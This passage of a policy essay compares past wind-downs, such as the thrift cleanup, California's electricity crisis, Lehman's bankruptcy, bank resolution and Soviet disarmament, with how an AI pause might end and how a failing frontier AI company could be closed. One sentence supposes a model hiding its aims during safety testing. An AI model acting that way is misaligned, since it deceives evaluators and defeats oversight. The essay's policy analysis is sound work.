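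The corporation dealt with 747 thrifts. In 1993 Congress moved its closing date a year earlier, to the end of 1995, and it closed on that date. A fund managed by the FDIC took over its remaining assets and debts. Unlike the CAB, the corporation had a named successor for its unfinished business from early on, and its work was shrinking anyway, since it took on only two failed thrifts in each of its last two years.

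Restoring the controls also led to lawsuits against the government. During the 1980s the government had persuaded healthier firms to take over failing thrifts by letting them count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill as capital. The 1989 law withdrew that permission, which left many buyers short of capital. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts. By July 2000, 141 buyers had sued and had won about $1.2 billion in judgments and settlements, though most of that was still under appeal.

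### California's electricity crisis

California began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s because its prices were among the highest in the United States. The state's three large private utilities had owned both power stations and the wires to people's homes. Under a 1996 law, power companies would compete to sell electricity in a wholesale market, and the utilities would buy it there for any customers who did not choose another supplier. The law also froze retail prices for up to four years, with an immediate 10% cut for households and small businesses.

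The freeze on retail prices was supposed to help the utilities. Everyone expected wholesale electricity to cost much less than customers were paying, and the utilities would use the difference to pay off old investments such as nuclear power stations. Joskow (2001) writes in *California's Electricity Crisis* that nobody raised the possibility that wholesale prices might go above the frozen retail price.

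A simple example shows what happens if they do. A utility's profit or loss on the power it buys and resells is:

electricity sold × (retail price − wholesale price)

Suppose a utility sells a million megawatt-hours a month at a frozen price of $60 each. If wholesale power costs $30, it makes $30 million a month. If the wholesale price rises to $150, it loses $90 million a month. Its customers still pay $60, so they have no reason to use less, and the utility has to keep supplying them. But if it had bought 80% of its power in advance at $40, its average cost would be $62 and its monthly loss only $2 million.

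California's utilities had little of this protection. They had sold all their fossil-fuel power stations in the state, partly because regulators ordered it, and had to buy the power they lacked at that day's wholesale price. When they asked in 1999 to sign longer contracts, the state regulator first refused and then allowed only a few kinds. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) says that no other electricity reform had combined free wholesale prices, fixed retail prices and full reliance on short-term purchases.

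For two years wholesale prices stayed close to the expected $25 to $30. Then in the summer of 2000 the weather was hot, natural gas became expensive and neighbouring states had less power to sell. The utilities were soon paying about $120 for electricity that they could resell for at most $65. By mid-December they were paying almost $400, and by the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day. The two largest utilities stopped paying their bills in January 2001, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April.

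Power companies would not sell to buyers who could not pay, so the state bought electricity itself. It had spent about $8 billion by May and signed long-term contracts worth around $50 billion more. Rolling blackouts still occurred on several days. Retail prices finally rose by 30 to 40% in June. By then wholesale prices were falling, and the new contracts locked the state into paying more than the market price.

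Sellers made the shortage worse. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, explains that demand for electricity hardly responds to price and that storing electricity is extremely expensive. When supply is tight, a company can therefore raise the price a lot by holding back a little power. Joskow attributes about a third of the wholesale price in the summer of 2000 to this kind of market power. Federal investigators later found that traders at Enron and other companies had also manipulated the market.

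Freeing retail prices at the same time would have kept the utilities solvent, but San Diego's experience suggests that voters would not have accepted it. Retail prices there had been free since January 2000. They rose with wholesale prices that summer, and the legislature capped them again after a public outcry. San Diego's utility still stayed solvent, unlike its larger neighbours, because the legislature promised it could recover its losses from customers later, and banks lent to it on that promise. The safer order was to let utilities sign long-term contracts before exposing them to the new market. Contracts would have limited the utilities' losses without passing sudden price rises on to households, and would have given sellers less to gain by holding back power.

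### Compute overhang

An AI pause is also a control that someone will eventually have to remove. The main worry about removing it is that the pause may leave a compute overhang, meaning unused computing capacity. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, sets out the argument. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips get better and more plentiful. A short pause in training might slow research slightly but would not slow progress in chips. When the pause ended, every developer would rush to use the new chips, and capability would jump instead of rising gradually. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find faults in weaker models before they build stronger ones.

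However, if the pause does not speed up chip production or research, AI will be no more capable after the jump than it would have been at that date without a pause. People lose the chance to learn from the models in between but gain time to prepare. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much researchers can learn about safety from the models they already have.

A second reply is that manufacturers build chip factories in response to expected orders, so a long pause should reduce investment and leave fewer unused chips. Developers in California similarly held back from building power stations, partly because they did not know what the new market's rules would be. That delay hurt California, but a delay in building chip factories during an AI pause would shrink the overhang.

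This reply is strong for a general halt that also limits chips, but much weaker for a cap on research compute. Under a cap, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and most of those chips could later be switched to research. If the cap ended suddenly, the company in Larsen and Dean's worked example could more than triple its research compute without buying any more chips. Plan A carries the same risk because it lets computing capacity keep growing.

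Better methods can also build up if researchers keep finding them in small experiments. A regulator can count chips, but it may not know how much the new methods help until somebody uses them in a large training run. This is a reason for a long halt to restrict research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose, even though that would hinder useful work.

Lifting the limits in steps would spread out the jump. Suppose the available compute doubles every year and developers pause for two years, which leaves them with four times as much as they were using. A regulator then lets the permitted amount double every six months. The limit has to catch up with a supply that is still growing, and the time this takes is:

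length of pause × *h* / (*p* − *h*)

Here *h* is the number of times a year that the available compute doubles, and *p* is the number of times a year that the permitted compute doubles. In the example, the answer is 2 × 1 / (2 − 1), or two years. If the permitted compute doubled only one and a half times a year, the answer would be four years. In both cases, developers would increase their training runs faster than before the pause, so even an exit in steps involves some acceleration. If the regulator allowed only the old rate of growth, the unused capacity would never run out, and the limit would in effect be permanent.

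Political pressure could also disrupt the schedule. *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose, who argued that countries outside a pause would catch up, and that the pressure to end it quickly would then make a gradual exit difficult. A published schedule might help a government resist that pressure, but it would help little if a rival had already caught up.

### Which AI controls should go last

The savings and loan crisis suggests that outside testing, audited compute reports and security for model weights should stay in place until well after limits on training are lifted. The incentives are similar. A developer that is losing the race can gain a great deal from a risky model, while a disaster could cost far more than the company is worth, leaving the public to bear the rest. A regulator that lifted the training limits first and planned to hire inspectors later would repeat the mistake of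 the early 1980s.

Limits on training and limits on use also affect each other. If a regulator allowed larger training runs while still banning companies from using the resulting models in research, strong models would accumulate unused, and lifting the ban would cause a sudden jump as they all entered use at once. A fixed waiting period for each model avoids this because models enter use one at a time. One reasonable order would be to raise the training limit in steps, keep a waiting period before research use throughout, and shorten that period only after several steps have gone well.

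### What would have to be true for a pause to end

Proposals for slowing AI are much more precise about how limits begin than about how they end.

| Proposal | What would end the limit | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 open letter) | Six months pass | What to do if the safety work is unfinished |
| Anthropic's training delay | The company judges its safety progress adequate | What counts as adequate |
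| Blocking models above a threshold | Safety and security improve to match capability | How much improvement is enough |
| Waiting period | A set number of days for each model | When to drop the rule itself |
| Research compute cap | A more durable agreement replaces it | What to do if no agreement comes |
| Plan A | High confidence that developers can build the most dangerous systems safely | How high, and whose confidence |
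| International halt | Years of successful alignment research, expert agreement and controls on misuse | Which experts, and how many must agree |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress repeals or amends it | What evidence should persuade Congress |

Some supporters of a halt think this vagueness is right. They would let a future governing body judge the evidence when developers present it, because that body will know more about AI than anyone does now. That is reasonable for the technical details, but it is riskier to leave open who decides and what happens if they cannot agree, because by the time the evidence arrives each side will know which answer suits it.

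In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end, as happened with some supposedly temporary halts to other technologies, including above-ground nuclear tests. A strict demand for proof of safety could make a pause permanent, since a model might hide its aims during testing and no test could completely rule this out. David Manheim suggested pausing only until governments had set up an agency to monitor new frontier models. That condition is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether the agency exists and has enough staff. But meeting it would show only that somebody is ready to look for danger, and the agency would still need a standard for approving a model.

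The law also has to specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) was set to close unless Congress voted to keep it, which worked because delay in ending fare control was costly and few people still wanted it. An AI pause with the same default could end before evaluators were ready. With the opposite default, a deadlocked committee could keep the pause going for decades. A compromise would be to let one small increase in training go ahead on a set date unless the regulator publishes reasons to stop it. Releasing model weights should always need active approval, since nobody can recall the copies.

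Regulators would also need the power to put limits back after a bad result. The government's dispute with the buyers of failing thrifts is a reason to write that power into every permission before companies spend billions of dollars assuming the limits are gone for good.

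## Closing a failing firm while its services continue

When a company runs out of money, bankruptcy law largely decides what happens to it. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating under a court's supervision while it restructures its debts or sells itself. Most creditors have to stop collecting in the meantime, under a rule called the automatic stay. This process suits an airline, whose planes are still useful a month later, but it worked badly for Lehman Brothers because an investment bank needs other firms to lend to it and trade with it every day.

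### Why bankruptcy failed at Lehman Brothers

Lehman's holding company filed for Chapter 11 on 15 September 2008. The group had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, and creditors claimed about $1.2 trillion. Its managers had barely prepared for bankruptcy. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) reports that the managers decided in August not to hire bankruptcy lawyers, partly because they thought planning for failure would bring it about. They hired bankruptcy lawyers five days before the filing. The day before the filing, they were still considering a six-month wind-down that depended on help from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which refused to lend unless the firm had a buyer.

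Lehman had about 6,000 derivatives contracts covering more than 900,000 trades. A derivative is an agreement whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. US law exempts derivatives from the automatic stay. The holding company had guaranteed nearly all of Lehman's contracts, so its bankruptcy counted as a default even where the subsidiary that had signed the contract was still in business. By mid-November, 733,000 trades had ended automatically. Trading partners ended contracts when they stood to gain from doing so, while those who owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts open and refused to make the payments due.

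The two sides then had to agree on what the contracts had been worth, at a time when hardly anyone was trading. About 1,000 contracts were still unsettled at the start of 2013.

Lehman's subsidiaries could not easily operate separately. The FDIC (2011), the federal deposit insurer, notes that the US brokerage owned computer systems that the whole group used and formally employed many of the group's staff, including some at foreign subsidiaries. The American and British brokerages also held securities for clients in each other's countries. Once courts and administrators in different countries took charge, each had to protect its own creditors while relying on systems that someone else controlled. The insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to the foreign companies. An American judge contradicted an earlier British ruling about who had first claim on the collateral in one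 common type of contract.

The US brokerage fared better because it had funding. It stayed out of bankruptcy at first, and the Federal Reserve lent it between $20 billion and $28 billion a day for three days. The British bank Barclays then took over the lending and bought the business a week after the parent's filing. Most customers could move their accounts to a solvent firm. But a clearing organisation reversed some transfers, which trapped $468 million of customers' assets until a court released them in February 2009.

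The damage also spread to people who had never dealt with Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, and its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. Other investors became alarmed, and withdrawals from American money market funds reached about $310 billion that week before the US Treasury announced a temporary guarantee.

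Fleming and Sarkar report that the first estimate of what creditors would recover was 21% of $362 billion in accepted claims. By March 2014 the figure had passed 28%, though some of that money went to other Lehman companies. Results depended heavily on which company owed the money:

| Creditors | Share recovered by March 2014 |
|---|---|
| Three derivatives subsidiaries | 100% |
| Largest derivatives subsidiary | 31% |
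| Holding company, senior unsecured debt | 27% |
| Holding company, subordinated debt | 0% |

Senior creditors of failed financial firms had historically recovered an average of 59% of what they were owed, and perhaps 37% to 44% in bad times. By 2014, Lehman's senior creditors had recovered less than 37%, although more payments were due.

Early estimates allowed $3.2 billion for Lehman's administrative expenses and $3.1 billion for its operating costs. A court-appointed examiner estimated that the sudden filing had destroyed up to $75 billion in value. That figure is disputed. It includes large losses on derivatives, and some trading partners at first exaggerated what Lehman owed them, though the court later corrected their claims.

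### How the FDIC would have done it

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the FDIC power to close large financial companies much as it already closed banks. The following year, the FDIC described how it could have used this power on Lehman:

1. From March 2008, its staff would have collected information inside the firm. Regulators would have told Lehman's board that no rescue was coming and set a deadline of July to find a buyer or raise capital.
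2. In August the FDIC would have invited bids for the whole business. Buyers could have left out $50 billion to $70 billion of doubtful assets, mostly property, or taken them with a promise that the FDIC would share the losses.
3. In early September it would have taken over the holding company and transferred the business to the winner, probably Barclays, at the same moment. Trading partners would then have had a solvent guarantor and little reason to end their contracts.
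4. Creditors would have received part of their money at once.

The FDIC calculated that ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar. It assumed losses of $40 billion on the doubtful assets. Shareholders had $20 billion at stake and subordinated lenders another $15 billion, and both would lose everything before anyone else lost anything. That left $5 billion for creditors who were owed $175 billion:

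recovery = 1 − (40 − 20 − 15) ÷ 175 = 0.97

William Kroener, a former general counsel of the FDIC, criticized nearly every step of the FDIC's hypothetical Lehman resolution in *Comment on Orderly Liquidation under Title II of Dodd-Frank and Chapter 14* (Kroener, 2012). He argued that the FDIC gave its hypothetical staff information that investigators had discovered only years later. He also objected that it assumed foreign regulators would cooperate, although Lehman's money had in fact become trapped abroad. The law initially limits FDIC borrowing to 10% of the company's assets, about $64 billion for Lehman, and Kroener thought the FDIC would have needed more immediately. FDIC staff replied that they could get around the limit by guaranteeing private loans.

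Kroener also doubted that all the other assets would have kept their value. If the remaining $140 billion had lost 10%, the same formula would give 89 cents. The result is even more sensitive to the assumption that nobody would call on the holding company's guarantees of its subsidiaries' debts.

Kroener was promoting a rival reform, in which a bankruptcy court rather than the FDIC would decide which creditors to favour. But the objections hold whichever reform is better, and 97 cents is best read as what a nearly perfect process might have achieved. The more modest claim that planning would have saved creditors a lot of money is well supported, and Fleming and Sarkar reach the same conclusion from the actual bankruptcy.

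The FDIC's record with ordinary banks is also evidence against the fear that kept Lehman's managers from planning. Between 1995 and 2007 it prepared to close 150 banks, and only 56 failed. The others may have survived for other reasons, but preparing for failure evidently did not cause them to fail. The FDIC says its arrival often pushed managers to look harder for a buyer or new capital.

### What a resolution plan contains

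Regulators call this kind of managed failure "resolution". After 2008 they developed a set of tools for large banks, each of which deals with something that went wrong at Lehman:

1. **A resolution plan, or "living will".** The company writes it while healthy. It lists which legal entity runs each business, where the money comes from, and which systems and foreign authorities are involved. If the plan is not credible, US regulators can impose stricter rules and eventually make the company sell operations.
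2. **Essential functions.** The company and its regulators list these, such as payments, and what each one needs to keep running. Other activities can then close.
3. **Loss-absorbing debt.** Under an international standard of 2015, the largest banks must have enough debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares, a step known as bail-in.
4. **A short stay on ending contracts.** Under the Dodd-Frank Act, derivatives partners must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day. If the FDIC moves their contracts to a solvent company by then, they cannot end them because of the failure.
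5. **A bridge company.** If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can create a temporary company to run the essential business. It replaces the managers responsible for the failure and leaves shareholders and most unsecured creditors behind with the old company.
6. **Liquidity.** The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the bridge company running. Asset sales repay the loan, and other financial companies cover any shortfall. The Resolution Trust Corporation, by contrast, had to wait for Congress to approve more money.

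An example shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, owes $85 billion to depositors and others whom the authorities want to protect, and has $10 billion of loss-absorbing bonds and $5 billion of shareholders' money. It then loses $8 billion. The shareholders lose their $5 billion, the bondholders lose $3 billion, and the remaining bonds become $7 billion of new shares. The bank is solvent again without money from taxpayers or new investors. But its assets are still mostly loans, which it cannot turn into cash overnight, so it will still need a lender if frightened depositors keep withdrawing their money.

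### Two banks in 2023

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. In an ordinary bank failure, the owners of those deposits might have had to wait for asset sales and take a loss. Over the weekend, the authorities used an exception for risks to the whole financial system to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. They also set up bridge banks, and the Federal Reserve created a new lending programme for other banks.

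The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains that officials feared runs at banks with similar customers and funding. The board, an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, still considers the failed banks' resolutions effective because shareholders and unsecured creditors got no bailout. But regulators had little planning information and little time, and the banks lacked the long-term debt that could have absorbed losses. The banks were not among the giant banks subject to the strictest rules, so the authorities had to improvise partly because they had misjudged which banks' failures would matter.

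Regulators had a plan for the failure of Credit Suisse. In early October 2022, when customers were withdrawing up to 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, the Swiss regulator was already meeting the bank's main foreign regulators. Together they prepared a bail-in of more than 50 billion francs of capital and debt, valued the bank twice, drafted the legal orders and cut the time they needed to five days, down from seven to ten. When a second run came in March 2023, they were ready to reopen the bank on Monday 20 March with capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far above the required level.

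On the Sunday, the government chose a merger with UBS, the other big Swiss bank. The merger needed emergency laws, which suspended the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on it and created two credit lines of up to 100 billion francs each. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion.

Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Investors holding a type of bond designed to absorb losses, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, got nothing. In a resolution, both groups would have lost everything. The merger calmed the markets, and in August of that year UBS gave up the government's guarantee without having used it.

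Swiss officials doubted that a bail-in would bring customers back and worried about its effect on bond markets. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was also unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to try closing a global bank, as BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) recounts.

The Financial Stability Board concludes that the framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative, but the Board wrote the framework and so is partly judging its own work. Foreign regulators did confirm that they were ready, but no one has yet tried a bail-in on a bank of this kind, and the 44% is a forecast. The preparation probably also helped by giving the government a fallback if UBS refused. But nobody had planned for selling the whole bank in a resolution, because it seemed too large and complex. This was a serious gap, and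 officials had to work out the terms of a sale within days. The law also lacked a permanent public source of cash for a bank in resolution. In December the Financial Stability Board (2023) announced that it would examine whether such funding was adequate across its member countries.

### Who pays while customers leave

Two computing companies have failed without causing much disruption, although neither had anything like a bank's resolution plan. UKCloud hosted data and software for British public bodies. A court ordered its liquidation in October 2022, and the government provided £20 million of working capital and agreed to cover some of the costs and liabilities of the official who ran the closure. By February 2023 UKCloud's services had stopped and its customers had moved to other suppliers, reportedly with no unexpected disruption to public services.

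Cyxtera, an American data centre operator, entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to keep it running while it restructured, and the company reported that its services continued without interruption.

Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, an independent researcher, compares the two cases in Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (November 2026). Wee proposes the term "continuity-funding gap", which amounts to this:

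gap = money needed to keep, move or safely close a service − money that can lawfully be used for this in time

A failing firm may have less usable money than it appears to, because its lenders may be entitled to seize its cash. Builder.ai, an AI-based software developer, entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after a lender took most of its money. Funds can also arrive too late to prevent harm, for example after a hospital has already lost a service.

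The British government covered UKCloud's funding gap because the customers were public bodies. Cyxtera's lenders presumably expected to recover more from a working company than from a closed one. Neither motive is certain to exist when an AI company fails. Its models might be useful to hospitals but cost more to run than they earn, and lenders would then have no reason to keep them running.

AI companies also depend on lenders with whom they have no contract, because a separate company often borrows to build a data centre and repays the debt from the rent. One such company issued $27.3 billion of debt for a campus in Louisiana that Meta agreed to lease. According to Internet Policy Review, Meta's commitments there cover repaying investors but don't settle whether a service running in the building could continue or move if something went wrong. A customer may therefore lose an AI service because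 a company two or three contracts away defaults.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, a chatbot company that lets people talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026. It had roughly 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), chief executive Colin Adams told the court that the company had high legal costs, had struggled to become profitable and had lost potential investors who worried about lawsuits. Families had sued over their children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating.

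The company wants to sell all or nearly all of its assets under court supervision. In a statement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it warned that the platform "will be wound down" unless a buyer offers to continue it. The company expected to complete the sale by the end of November or early December. Meanwhile, it kept the service and paid subscriptions running, and users could download their data or delete their accounts.

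CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. That brings in money for creditors but does not keep the platform open. The licence excludes users' data and conversations, so another buyer could still bid for them. Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data, a sale that breaks the policy needs court approval after a privacy ombudsman is appointed.

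Character.AI had begun to lose its most valuable parts before the bankruptcy, because Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes this as an unusual way to acquire a company. Because Google has licensed the technology, it may outlive the service whatever the court decides. Users have had at least several weeks' warning, which is more than OpenAI gave before it removed GPT-4o in 2025. They can download their conversations but still have no fallback, and the downloads may not be much of a substitute for lonely teenagers who spent hours a day with one character.

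### A resolution plan for a frontier AI company

Character.AI mainly provided entertainment and companionship, but a failure at a frontier AI company could affect far more essential services. Wee reports that about half of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service can use AI tools to help read chest X-rays, and that 86% of British financial firms in a recent survey used AI. Not all of these tools depend on frontier models, and many users could switch within hours, as Notion did when it lost Fable 5. The failing company would have to identify the users who could not switch that quickly.

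A plan would start with those customers. For each essential use, it would list a replacement model and the time the customer needs to test it. Hospitals might need months, because a new model can make different mistakes even if its average score is higher. The company could then give these customers priority for the computing capacity it can still afford.

Compute contracts should be easier to protect than Lehman's derivatives. In a US bankruptcy, a supplier generally cannot cancel a contract just because its customer has filed, but the customer has to keep paying. A plan would therefore need a reserve that lenders cannot seize. A rough formula for its size is:

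reserve = monthly cost of essential services × months needed to move customers + monthly cost of security × months until someone else takes over the weights or destroys them

If essential services cost $100 million a month for four months and security costs $10 million a month for a year, the company needs $520 million. It would have to start the wind-down while it still had that much, as the FDIC would have done by giving Lehman until July. Contracts with data-centre owners would also need a clause that keeps the service running for a while if the owner fails.

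The weights are the hardest part of closing an AI company because they may be its most valuable asset, and a bankrupt company's managers are supposed to get as much as they can for its creditors. The highest bidder might have poor security or want to remove the model's safeguards. A plan could require an up-to-date list of every copy, including those held by cloud partners, and place the encryption keys with a custodian who could release them only to an approved buyer. Creditors would need to know about these restrictions before lending so they could charge for the risk, much as buyers of loss-absorbing bonds do.

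Someone also has to guard the weights until the sale, so the reserve should cover extra pay to keep essential staff. The Financial Stability Board found that the ability to activate retention plans for key staff quickly was critical in the 2023 American bank failures. An AI company should agree on such plans well before a bankruptcy, since competitors can hire people away from a struggling company at any time, as Google did at Character.AI.

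Regulators would approve possible buyers in advance, as the FDIC does when it invites bidders for a failing bank. A buyer would have to show that it can protect the weights and would accept any limits on training or research use that applied to the old company. The list might be very short, because few firms can afford a frontier AI company and most of those already compete with it. Selling to one of them would keep the service going, as the sale to UBS did, but would also give a leading developer more chips, staff and research. A regulator trying to slow AI might prefer to sell the customer business and lock away the unreleased models.

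Existing law covers some of this:

| Part of the plan | What the law already requires | What a plan would add |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The EU Data Act makes cloud providers help customers switch, and another EU law requires financial firms to have tested exit plans | A duty on the AI company to arrange replacements for essential uses |
| Compute contracts | US bankruptcy law generally stops suppliers from cancelling because of the filing | A protected reserve to keep paying them |
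| Custody of weights | California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for the most capable models | A custodian and a list of copies that outlast the company |
| Security staff | Ordinary employment and bankruptcy law on wages | Retention pay agreed in advance |
| Permitted buyer | Competition authorities and foreign-investment reviewers can block some sales | A test of whether the buyer can keep the model secure |

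The EU rules leave exit planning to customers, who may all need the same few replacement suppliers at once. Britain goes further by making some technology suppliers, those its Treasury designates as critical to finance, prepare to end or transfer their services in an orderly way. Wee raises the question of funding and lists encryption keys, licences, staff and spare capacity among the things a transfer may require. Bank resolution is the closest working model for the custodian and the approved buyer.

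That approach depends on an authority like the FDIC, which has closed banks for decades and can borrow the money to do it. A government could create a similar authority for AI, but a bridge company would put a frontier AI developer under state control, and officials might be tempted to keep the company or use its strongest models themselves. The law could reduce that danger by letting the bridge company run existing models for essential customers, forbidding it to train new ones, and setting a deadline for it to close. A healthy company that wanted to stop could pay for its own wind-down, so it would not need a bridge company, but it could use the same plan.

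## Dismantling weapons programmes

A government that ends a weapons programme still has dangerous material and people who know how to use it, and other governments will want proof that it has kept nothing back. An AI developer that stopped would face much the same problems with its weights, chips and researchers. The end of the Cold War produced two different examples. The Soviet Union broke up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons across four new states, while South Africa took apart a small arsenal in secret and then had to convince inspectors that it was gone.

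### Moving the warheads and buying the uranium

In 1991 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited what would have been the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. *With Courage and Persistence*, published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that later ran the American response, describes warheads and technology in the former Soviet Union as vulnerable to diversion or sale. In 1991 Congress set up the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure them. It paid for secure rail wagons and storage containers, and for crews to cut up missiles and bombers and blow up silos. Congress had allocated $1.6 billion by November 1997, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (1997).

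The warheads went to Russia, which had the plants to dismantle them. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in April 1995 and Ukraine in June 1996. Belarus followed that November. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan from a poorly guarded factory, with the Kazakh government's agreement.

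These transfers left three fewer countries with nuclear weapons, but Russia now had an enormous stock of weapons uranium and little money to guard it. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 metric tons of it over 20 years. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was useless for bombs and shipped it as fuel for American power stations. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by the buyer's successor company, Centrus Energy, puts the programme's value at $8 billion and the fuel at more than 14,000 metric tons. Each kilogram of weapons uranium became about 28 kilograms of fuel, and reversing the dilution would require an enrichment plant. Because power companies bought the fuel, the purchase cost taxpayers nothing. According to the NZ Herald, the programme also aimed to keep Russia's nuclear workers paid.

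The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden on the Completion of the U.S* (2013) traces the fuel to 20,000 Russian warheads. That works out at exactly 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, so the figure is better understood as an amount of uranium than as a count of dismantled warheads. American monitors could watch the Russians dilute the uranium but not dismantle the warheads.

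The Congressional Research Service (2006) recorded doubts about whether Russia would let Americans into its weapons facilities and whether US agencies were coordinating their work. Plutonium was harder to dispose of than uranium because turning it into reactor fuel cost more than the fuel was worth. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 metric tons of plutonium each, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

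Model weights have no equivalent of dilution. A company can add safeguards to a model, but anyone who steals the weights can train most of them away, and the same weights may be both useful and dangerous. The rail wagons and containers are a better precedent. The United States paid to secure a former enemy's weapons because a theft would have endangered everyone. Governments could pay for encrypted storage and for hardware that runs a model without letting staff copy it, including at companies that cannot afford such protection. An American government might hesitate to pay for a Chinese developer's security, but both countries would suffer if a third party stole the weights.

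### What Ukraine got in return

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, though Russia kept the launch codes. Ukrainian leaders bargained for more than two years over the removal of the warheads. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised money.

In Budapest that December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of security assurances. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping these promises. American negotiators avoided the word "guarantee" because in their alliances it implied a commitment to fight. The memorandum contained no penalties for breaking the promises. The three countries also promised to seek help for Ukraine from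 the UN Security Council if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons or threatened to, but Russia has a veto there.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

John Mearsheimer's *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) had argued that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter Russia. But Ukraine could not launch the missiles it had, and it lacked the plants to maintain their warheads. To take control of them, it would have had to defy both Moscow and Washington while its economy was collapsing. Ukraine gave up the chance to build a deterrent rather than a working one, so the bargain looks more reasonable than hindsight suggests, although the assurances it received were weak.

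Ukraine received fuel and money as it gave up its warheads, and Russia could not take those benefits back by later breaking its word. The promises about later conduct depended on each signatory choosing to keep them. A country or company that gives up a lead in AI should therefore ask for benefits at each step, and for penalties that the violator cannot veto.

A party to an agreement may also want to keep enough chips to restart if the other side cheats. That would worry the other side, which cannot easily tell whether the chips are insurance or preparation for cheating. A workable agreement has to settle how quickly each party could restart.

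### Keeping experts from selling what they know

Soviet weapons scientists lost most of their income in the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes American programmes meant to stop them from passing their knowledge to states that wanted weapons. Western governments, Japan and Russia also founded a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research.

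Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such help mattered in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). They asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20% said they would. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the scientists.

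The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on what people said they might do, and some would have hidden an interest in working for North Korea. Grants also went to scientists who applied and whom Western funders liked, and these scientists might never have gone to such countries even without a grant.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) avoids the second problem. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros began giving $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, then worth many months' salary. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles in leading journals in the previous five years. Scientists just above and just below that cutoff were probably similar in other ways, so Ganguli could attribute later differences between them to the grant. Because of the grant, recipients published more than twice as much and were more likely to stay in science.

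Ganguli's result is good evidence that small grants can keep researchers at work when their salaries have collapsed. But the study covered scientists in general, few of whom knew how to build a weapon, and its result applies most directly to those near the cutoff. Scientists who stayed in research could also still have sold secrets. Together the two studies make it likely that grants reduced the danger, but neither shows by how much.

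South Africa did less for its experts. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that Advena, the newest weapons laboratory, laid off half its staff in 1991. At another weapons site in 1993, workers were making magnets of a size and strength used in uranium centrifuges. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suspects but does not claim that this work helped the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose network sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya. Parliament made it a crime to help anyone develop nuclear weapons only in August 1993, two years after the layoffs.

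Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict under an AI halt. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year would cost $10 billion a year, more than the 20-year uranium purchase. Governments could afford that, though pay alone may not retain people who are already rich. An AI researcher can also pass on a useful method in a short conversation, without moving abroad.

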